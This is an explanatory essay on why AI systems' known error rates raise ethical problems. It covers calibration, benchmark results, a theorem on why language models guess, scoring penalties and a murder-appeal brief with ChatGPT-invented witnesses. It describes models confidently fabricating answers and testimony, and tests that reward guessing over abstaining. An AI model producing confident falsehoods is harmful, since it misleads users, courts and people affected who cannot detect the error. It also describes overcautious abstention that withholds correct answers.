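# Why known limits of AI systems keep causing ethical problems in public use

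## How AI systems fail and when a failure wrongs someone

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that used to require human judgment, such as answering questions in plain language, matching a face to a name or steering a car. Most of them learn from large numbers of examples, and their makers release them knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. Google puts the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" under every AI-written answer in its search results, according to the technology news site The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Such a system can still be well worth having, but its known limits create ethical problems because the maker knows about the errors in general, while other people encounter the individual errors and often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

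### Terms

An error is a wrong output, such as a search summary that gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy. A system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong on a stated set of tasks. The rate depends on the tasks chosen, and a system that is nearly always right about closing times may do badly on tax law.

Brittleness is failure caused by a small or irrelevant change in the input or situation. For example, a chatbot might count five mugs in one photograph, then count four in another taken after someone slides two of the mugs together.

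Overconfidence means stating or implying more certainty than the system's record supports. A chatbot may give a bus time from an old timetable in the same assured tone as the capital of France, and the passenger has only that tone to judge the answer by. When a language model (the kind of program that runs a chatbot) confidently states a plausible falsehood, it is usually called a hallucination.

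Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The Decoder reported that the leading models of early 2025 were very poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where they expressed high certainty and were wrong more than 80% of the time. The test was built from questions that leading models had gotten wrong, so it makes them look worse than a typical set of questions would. An overconfident system could do less harm by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing.

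Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. A program that sorts photographs well in daylight may fail when the lighting changes. When the shift is large, the failure is predictable, but it still surprises the person relying on the program.

Many systems give each case a score and act when the score passes a threshold. A spam filter, for example, produces a false positive when it sends a job offer to the junk folder and a false negative when it lets a scam through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

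Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, faced the same trade-off when they used a language model to pick out posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts. They preferred false positives to false negatives because a later stage could remove false positives but could not recover missed posts. They then checked 50 accepted posts and 50 rejected ones, and their figures work out at 15 false positives and one false negative. One miss is too few to pin the rate down, but the filter rejected about five million posts, so a 2% miss rate would mean 100,000 missed posts. How much a small error rate matters depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined.

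### Easy questions, asked more than once

The brittleness of AI systems is clearest on questions that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 such questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

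The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. They scored 100% on a lenient measure, which requires only one success in several tries. They averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a strict measure, which credits a family only if the model is right on all four variants and across repeated attempts. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one. So the best models can answer these questions but do not always do so. For a user this may be worse than a plain inability, since a successful trial run is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

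This test will tend to overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in at least one of four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a person. The drop from one try to consistent success is harder to attribute to this selection, because both figures come from the same questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged position, direction or path in an image made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%.

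### Small rates and large numbers

If a billion people each ask a chatbot one consequential question a week and 0.1% of the answers are wrong, there will be a million wrong answers a week. The billion is realistic because OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from December 2026. The 0.1% is only an assumption, and it is lower than some measured error rates.

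For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches and found the AI summaries right 85% of the time in an October test and 91% the following February, after Google had switched to a newer model. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, used the remaining 9% and Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate that Google produces about 225 billion false or misleading summaries annually. Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate works only if about half of all searches bring up a summary. It also assumes that people's searches resemble Oumi's questions, which came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to catch hallucinations. Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi also didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, a comparison needed to judge whether the summaries do more good than harm.

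When a system has very many users, even rare kinds of users are numerous. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this at approximately 490,000 people (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A developer that tests its system on typical users will rarely encounter these people, though an error may harm them the most.

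The same multiplication applies to one person over time. Let p be the chance that any one answer is wrong. The chance that it is right is 1−p, and the chance that k independent answers are all right is (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1−(1−p)^k.

If a system gets 0.1% of questions wrong, about 18% of users who each ask it 200 questions, or about four a week for a year, would get at least one wrong answer. At an error rate of 3%, close to the single-try rate of the best models on Humanity's First Exam, at least one failure becomes more likely than not by the 23rd try.

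The formula assumes that failures are independent, but the clusters on that exam suggest that they often are not. If errors cluster on certain topics or pictures, there will still be a million a week, but fewer than 18% of people will encounter one, and those people will encounter several.

Repetition matters most for AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little supervision, because one bad step can spoil everything after it. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent in ShellBench, a November 2026 test, finished only 62.5% of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Compounding errors are probably part of the reason, but the jobs were also deliberately messy, with outdated records mixed with good ones.

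### When an error becomes a wrong

Most errors wrong nobody. If a chatbot misreads a colour on a neon sign, the person looking at the sign shrugs. Rowe and colleagues separate AI risk, the probability beforehand that a hazard occurs, from AI harm, an actual setback to somebody's interests, autonomy or lived experience. Even a harm need not be a wrong. A patient who agrees to an operation after an honest account of the odds, and is unlucky, has suffered a harm, but the surgeon has not wronged them. Four questions help to tell the difference:

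- Who bears the harm?
- Who knew of the limit?
- Could the person have detected the error?
- Who could have prevented it?

In a hypothetical case, a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to contest an eviction notice. The chatbot's answer is 30 days, but the law allows only 14, and by the time she files, she has lost the right to contest the notice.

She and her children bear the harm, though the children never used the chatbot and so never accepted any of the risk that a user arguably accepts.

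The company certainly knew that its chatbot makes mistakes, but it probably did not know about this one. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers often cannot explain how their models behave, anticipate particular failures or show that these will not happen. But if the company's own tests had shown frequent mistakes about legal deadlines, it would have known much more than the tenant could learn from a general notice that the chatbot may be wrong.

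She could have caught the mistake by looking up the statute, if she had had any reason to doubt the answer. A link to a source helps only when the source supports the answer, and The Decoder reports that in Oumi's February test, 56% of the correct summaries could not be checked against the pages they linked to, up from 37% in October. People also tend to check less than they could, which is called automation bias. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. This result may not apply to an eviction, because the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether people must answer for the result. Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need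 to check it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

Usually more than one party could have prevented the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). The company that built the chatbot could have made it abstain from answering questions about legal deadlines or send people to the court's own page. If the tenant found the chatbot on a housing charity's website, the charity is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use whether or not it built it. The charity could have blocked legal questions or had a lawyer test the answers. The tenant could have phoned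 the court, but she was the least able to know that she needed to.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who is most responsible for addressing them. The experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds, and could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, meaning that those best placed to reduce a risk are not those who suffer from it. They add that this is common in other fields, such as engineering, where the public is also most exposed to safety failures. The ratings cover 24 broad risks, many of them far larger than a wrong date, so they show who experts hold responsible in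 general but cannot settle who was at fault towards one tenant.

Without the chatbot, a tenant who would have asked nobody else might never have learned that a deadline existed. If the company withdrew the chatbot, others would lose correct answers that arrived in time. Anyone who claims that somebody should have prevented an error has to count that loss.

### What "cannot be eliminated" can mean

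A company may reply that nobody could have prevented the error, because errors of this kind cannot be eliminated. "Cannot be eliminated" can mean three different things, and each meaning excuses something different.

Some failures can be mathematically impossible to eliminate. Given certain assumptions, no system can avoid every error, however much anyone spends on it. One theorem shows this for guessing by language models. Such a proof covers only systems that fit its assumptions, so the first step is to check whether the product does. If it does, nobody can fairly blame the maker for not eliminating every error, but the maker still chooses where to offer the system and what to tell people about it.

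In other cases, a failure can be eliminated only by making the system much less useful. A chatbot could avoid all falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to every question, and a spam filter could stop every scam by blocking all mail, but neither would be useful. Somebody has therefore decided how many errors to accept to keep the system useful, and they need to justify that decision to the people affected by the errors, particularly when those people don't benefit from the system.

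Often, though, the phrase means only that nobody has managed it yet. Most of Bengio and colleagues' findings on reliability, which they define as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, are of this kind. They found that systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that hallucinations were less common. But leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates, and no combination of methods ensured the high reliability that critical uses require. Developers can train a model on difficult inputs or let it look things up in a database, which reduces failures but usually doesn't eliminate them. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the available safeguards are applied.

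That finding applies to the methods of early 2026 and can go out of date. The miscounted mugs are a limit of the same kind, since no theorem shows that counting them is impossible and the best models get such questions right on some tries. A maker whose system has such a limit can wait, or can release it only for some purposes, since an error rate that is tolerable in a pub quiz may be indefensible for eviction deadlines.

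## Why chatbots guess when they do not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that language models must sometimes guess wrongly. In November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained or asked for context.

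Kalai and colleagues trace chatbots' guessing to how models first learn from text and how developers score them afterwards. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which benefits from an explanation that blames tests used across the industry. Readers can check the mathematics, but the argument about scoring rests partly on judgment.

### Using a language model to judge statements

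In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it a probability for every possible statement. Nobody labels the statements true or false, but the model can still be used to judge whether they are valid, by counting every statement with a probability above a chosen threshold as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on this test must also make many errors when it writes.

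Their setting is a finite collection of plausible statements, such as "Ana Petrov was born on 3 May". V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains no errors. Now someone tosses a coin. On heads they draw a statement from the source of the training text, and on tails they pick one of the errors at random. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" if it does not. Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

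err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements in the coin-toss test that the model's verdict gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and every birthday has 364 wrong dates.
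- δ measures miscalibration. Among all the statements that the model rates above 1/|E|, it is the gap between how often the model generates one and how often the training source does.

This is a narrower sense of calibration than the match between stated confidence and accuracy. It compares the model's output with its training text and does not involve any confidence stated to users.

The theorem holds because each kind of mistake in the test has a counterpart in the model's writing. A false positive is an error that the model generates with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The test presents that error with a probability of 1/(2|E|), because tails comes up half the time, so the model generates it more than twice as often as the test presents it. The model's error rate is therefore at least twice the probability of a false positive on the test.

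A false negative is a valid statement to which the model gives a probability at or below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, low-probability statements also make up 30% of the model's own output. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors. Combining this result with the one for false positives gives the theorem.

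The bound can be very tight. Suppose one person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model cannot answer "I don't know" and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the verdict on every date is "error". This verdict is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, so err_iiv is one half. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365. Both are 99.73% to two decimal places.

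Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model generated its high-rated statements more often than the training source does, scaling their probabilities down a little would improve its predictions, and training tends to continue until no such easy improvement remains. However, a small δ does not require knowledge, since a useless model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

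### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 treats writing as a problem of telling valid statements from errors, and some statements offer a model no pattern to learn from. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, compares learning such facts to labelling photographs of pets with their birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to do reliably.

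To estimate how many such facts a model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she saw only once, the method puts the chance that her next sighting will be a new species at 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the text never contained. A pretrained model has to guess these and will nearly always be wrong, so it should make errors on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The errors fall on people whose birthdays are missing from the text, since a model can memorise the birthdays that appeared once.

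The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples the next term is also about half a point, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples that term would be 12 points, and the guarantee would be much weaker.

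The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output cannot depend on answers that were never in its training data. The missing birthdays might as well be drawn at random after training, so no training method can beat chance at guessing them. Filling the training text with examples of "I don't know" does not help, because a calibrated model copies the text's mixture of answers and abstentions, and its answers about missing facts are still guesses. The supplement also shows that the bound is close to the best possible, because a model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses at the rest nearly reaches it.

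In this idealised setting, the facts are random and unrelated, each can be written in only one way, and the training text contains no falsehoods. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala was even more idealised. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework defines a fact as any statement in the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. Real training text contains falsehoods and many ways of stating the same fact, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. They report that follow-up experiments largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training text.

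The result does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. However, chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though most references should appear repeatedly because authors advertise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

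The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it, made errors of this sort. Such a model cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of", which are the same when the sentence begins with "He". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. That error was unavoidable for trigram models, but it disappeared when developers built models that use more of the sentence. A proof of this kind therefore applies only to a particular model design, which developers can change.

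Neither result explains why a chatbot misreports a document that the user has just supplied.

### How scoring rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and truthful, which has substantially reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of incentives, since developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but if it answers "I don't know", it earns nothing.

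Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten evaluations they looked at from popular leaderboards, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its marking instructions, an "I don't know" would probably score only 3 or 4 out of 10, since it doesn't help with the user's problem, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Adding a calibration score does not fix this. Humanity's Last Exam reports one alongside accuracy, but a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

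Results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi used to test Google's summaries, show that models with similar accuracy scores can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. By OpenAI's figures, its older model o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right about a quarter of the time and GPT-5-thinking-mini almost half the time.

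OpenAI nevertheless released the more cautious model, so accuracy scores evidently do not determine what a company ships. They are one pressure among several, and a company may also want its chatbot to answer because users like getting answers. The analysis of incentives shows that standard scoring favours guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from the scoring.

### What a penalty changes

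An old remedy from school examinations is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p − (1−p)·L

and is worth making only when p is above L/(1+L). Take a model that is 60% sure. If an error costs 1, a guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so guessing pays. If an error costs 3, it earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. The threshold for answering is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

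No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. A penalty of 9 seems low for a wrong answer to the tenant who missed her eviction deadline. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an open rubric, in which each test question states its penalty so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it is not.

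To see what difference it makes, they tested four leading models and a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. The user gets the first answer if they are, and "I don't know" otherwise. They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, at first without mentioning any penalty. The table shows the results, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

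| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for every right one. Users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one should want it. But it lowered the usual accuracy score of all four models by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who judges models by that score would reject it. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

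Kalai and colleagues then added the penalty to each question. This improved the models' behaviour even without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The check raised the scores further, and it now helped every model at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result slightly overstates the proposal's benefit, though. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers, and the accuracy gain of one or two points comes from that replacement.

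At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. So the models were overconfident even when the question included the penalty for a wrong answer, and better scoring rules could remove that overconfidence only if they changed how developers train models. The models would probably be less overconfident on ordinary questions than on SimpleQA's.

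### How often current models guess

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced one in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It measures both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models must answer without tools such as web search. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

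The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. This is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered in part or declined to answer. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would therefore have a rate of 100%, while a model that got four wrong and abstained on the other 96 would have a rate of 4%.

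Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. The difference between those figures means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate, the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer, was about 57% (12 out of 21).

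Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Claude Fable 5.2's share. It probably gave fewer right answers as a result. Settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Argon scored no higher than 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it got at most about 65% of the questions right and left at least about a third without a full answer.

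Which of the two is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.2's score drops to 79 − 36 = 43, and Gemini 4 Argon would beat it by getting half the questions right. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 falls to −29, and Gemini 4 Argon would need only about 6% right to do better. Nobody told either model about such penalties, and both might have abstained more if someone had. A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful. The third lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably abstains on most questions.

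Anthropic's recent models have moved toward answering more questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 led a general ranking of AI models while its hallucination rate climbed to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. In September, on the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net scores were level. It was therefore worse for users who are harmed more by a wrong answer than they are helped by a right one.

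Artificial Analysis now penalizes guessing in its general ranking. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the total score, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave full answers to the 9% of questions on which it now abstains or answers in part, and got one in ten of them right, it would gain about 0.1 points in the ranking for accuracy and lose about 2 for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues ask for a similar change to the main scoreboards, because a separate hallucination test has little influence.

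Models have also improved quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later the best score was 67, on a version of the test without some questions that Artificial Analysis had removed because they had become too easy.

### Whether guessing is inevitable

Theorem 1 applies to every language model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, as it tends to be straight after pretraining. A model whose training text always gives a date for a birthday could answer "I don't know" to every birthday question and make no errors. The theorem would still hold, because the model's output would differ completely from its training text, making δ equal to 1 and the lower bound negative. Later training can move a model in this direction, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that does not hallucinate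 should therefore be poorly calibrated in their sense.

They therefore describe hallucination as an unintended result of how models are trained and scored "rather than an inherent LLM [large language model] deficiency". OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

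A model can abstain, but abstaining on the right questions is difficult. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment did this poorly when the penalty was high. The consistency check helped a lot but still let through wrong answers to 9% to 20% of the questions, presumably because a model can make the same mistake twice. No theorem rules out a much better method, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% suggests that developers are finding better ones. For a product on the market, then, the claim that hallucination cannot be eliminated means either that nobody has managed it yet or that eliminating it would require sacrificing too many right answers.

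Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a separate argument for inevitability, based on the theory of computation, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input, and call any output that differs from the correct one a hallucination. They number all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it. Every model on the list is likewise wrong on infinitely many questions, however it was trained.

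This argument is valid, and it covers finished products as well as pretrained models. But it shows little about the errors that people actually encounter. The correct answers in the proof are defined only to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that eviction deadlines or birthdays behave like that. A computer could store every birthday in a table, so no limit of computation prevents it from giving the right one. Failing on infinitely many questions can also mean failing on a negligible share of them. A chatbot that failed only on questions longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many, and no user would notice. The proof's definition also counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so admitting ignorance cannot be a remedy under that definition.

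Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalised this objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They proved that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even though the set of failures remains infinite. This condition is hard to meet for facts that appear once or never in the training data, because good data on them is scarce. The computability argument still shows that no company can guarantee that a general chatbot will be right about every possible question.

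### The maker's choice of how often to guess

A maker has a good deal of control over how often its product guesses. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on a cautious OpenAI model they call GPT-5-mini. It answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. They then told the same model that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess. Non-answers fell to 1.5%, while correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong answers to 76.7%. A deployer can also add an instruction like this without retraining the model.

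In the experiment, the instruction to guess produced about 250 more right answers and about 2,400 more wrong ones across 4,326 questions, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Guessing at that rate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong deadline does more harm than that to a tenant who would have phoned the court if the chatbot had said it didn't know.

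Other abstentions harm users more. For every nineteen wrong answers the consistency check withheld from Gemini 3 Pro's users, it also withheld about ten right ones. An answer that is right a third of the time can be useful to someone who can check it, such as a reader who needs a name to search for. A chatbot that declines every question about the law or a worrying symptom fails the people it would have answered correctly. Those people have good reason to complain but seldom know it, because they never see the withheld answer.

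A chatbot can also give a labelled guess, such as "probably 14 days, but check with the court", which falls between a flat answer and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues say that their scoring, which has categories only for right, wrong and abstained, should be extended to cover such answers. They also warn that some users ignore notes about low confidence, and for those users it may be better to withhold the guess.

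Users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be, so somebody else has to set the default. The maker can do this better than the user because it can measure how often its model is wrong about different subjects, such as legal deadlines and films, and set a stricter threshold for deadlines. A deployer such as the housing charity can also instruct the chatbot to give a deadline only when it is more than 90% sure. The results at high penalties suggest that the models of early 2026 would have followed such an instruction badly, so the charity would still need to test the answers.

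## Invented testimony in a murder appeal

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT. The brief described testimony from witnesses who did not exist, although Aarons had given ChatGPT a transcript of the trial.

### The brief and the court's order

In 2025 a New Mexico court sentenced Oscar Renee Sandoval, who had pleaded not guilty, to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons, who has practised law for more than 40 years, took on the appeal that year. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings,"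 he later told the justices, as Olaque (2026) reports in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*.

Appeal judges work from the trial record instead of hearing the witnesses again, so a false account of that record can mislead them about the whole case.

Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) goes through the court's order in State v. Sandoval point by point. Aarons, Sandoval's lawyer, admitted that the brief contained false testimony from four "wholly fabricated witnesses", two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions. Some of the false testimony was damaging to Sandoval. In the brief, one real witness testified that Sandoval had threatened him, and the man's wife testified about the threats.

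The court ordered Aarons to explain himself, and he appeared on 21 August. Justice C. Shannon Bacon told him that he had either buried his head in the sand or taken a gamble, and that neither was consistent with a lawyer's code of conduct. Aarons pointed out that he had recently completed courses on AI, according to Internet for Lawyers' *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper ‘Supervision’ of Generative AI Output*. He told Reuters that he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate, and called the brief "an honest mistake".

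All five justices joined the order of 9 September. They fined Aarons $5,000, payable to a client protection fund, and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board. He may not appear before the justices until any disciplinary proceedings are over. They also found that he had shown "a lack of concern for his client", whom he had not told about the false statements or the contempt proceedings.

Sandoval's appeal is still pending. The justices struck out all the briefs filed so far and appointed the public defender's office to represent him. They expect to hear the case in their 2026–2027 term, after a new round of briefs.

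### Departing from a supplied document

The theorem on rare facts does not explain this failure, since ChatGPT could have taken the names of the witnesses from the transcript.

A language model produces a summary word by word, and the probability of each word depends both on the document and on patterns from training. Accounts of murder trials often include police officers, threats and descriptions of what the gunman wore, so sentences about these things are probable in a summary of a murder trial even if nobody testified to them. This may have caused the errors in Aarons' brief. ChatGPT may also have processed only part of a long transcript, or the computer-generated transcript may have contained mistakes. The justices did not need to know the cause, since Aarons was responsible for the brief.

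Nothing suggests that errors of this kind are mathematically unavoidable, and some are easy to catch. A program can check whether each name and quotation in a summary appears in the source. A search of the transcript for "Amarillo", the surname of one of the invented officers, would presumably have found nothing. But a name search cannot catch false testimony attributed to a real witness, so somebody has to find and read the relevant part of the transcript.

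Companies that sell legal research tools try to reduce hallucinations by having the software search a database of court decisions and give the model the passages it finds. The search can still return the wrong case, or the model can misstate the right one. *Hallucination Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The study tested tools from 2024 and included deliberately difficult questions, so the rate in ordinary legal work today is probably lower.

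Newer figures come from outside legal research. *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025), by the AI search company Vectara, tests models by asking them to summarize an article using only the information in it. In November 2025, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, added unsupported material to more than 10% of their summaries. Software graded the summaries, and most of the articles were far shorter than a murder trial transcript.

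These figures show that supplying documents does not eliminate errors, though they don't measure how likely a current model is to invent a witness. Courts have also seen errors from products made for lawyers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a drug-trafficking defendant's appeal because his briefs contained quotations that appear in no legal authority. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that he had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. The court also refused to pay him for his work on the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

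### Counting the cases that courts catch

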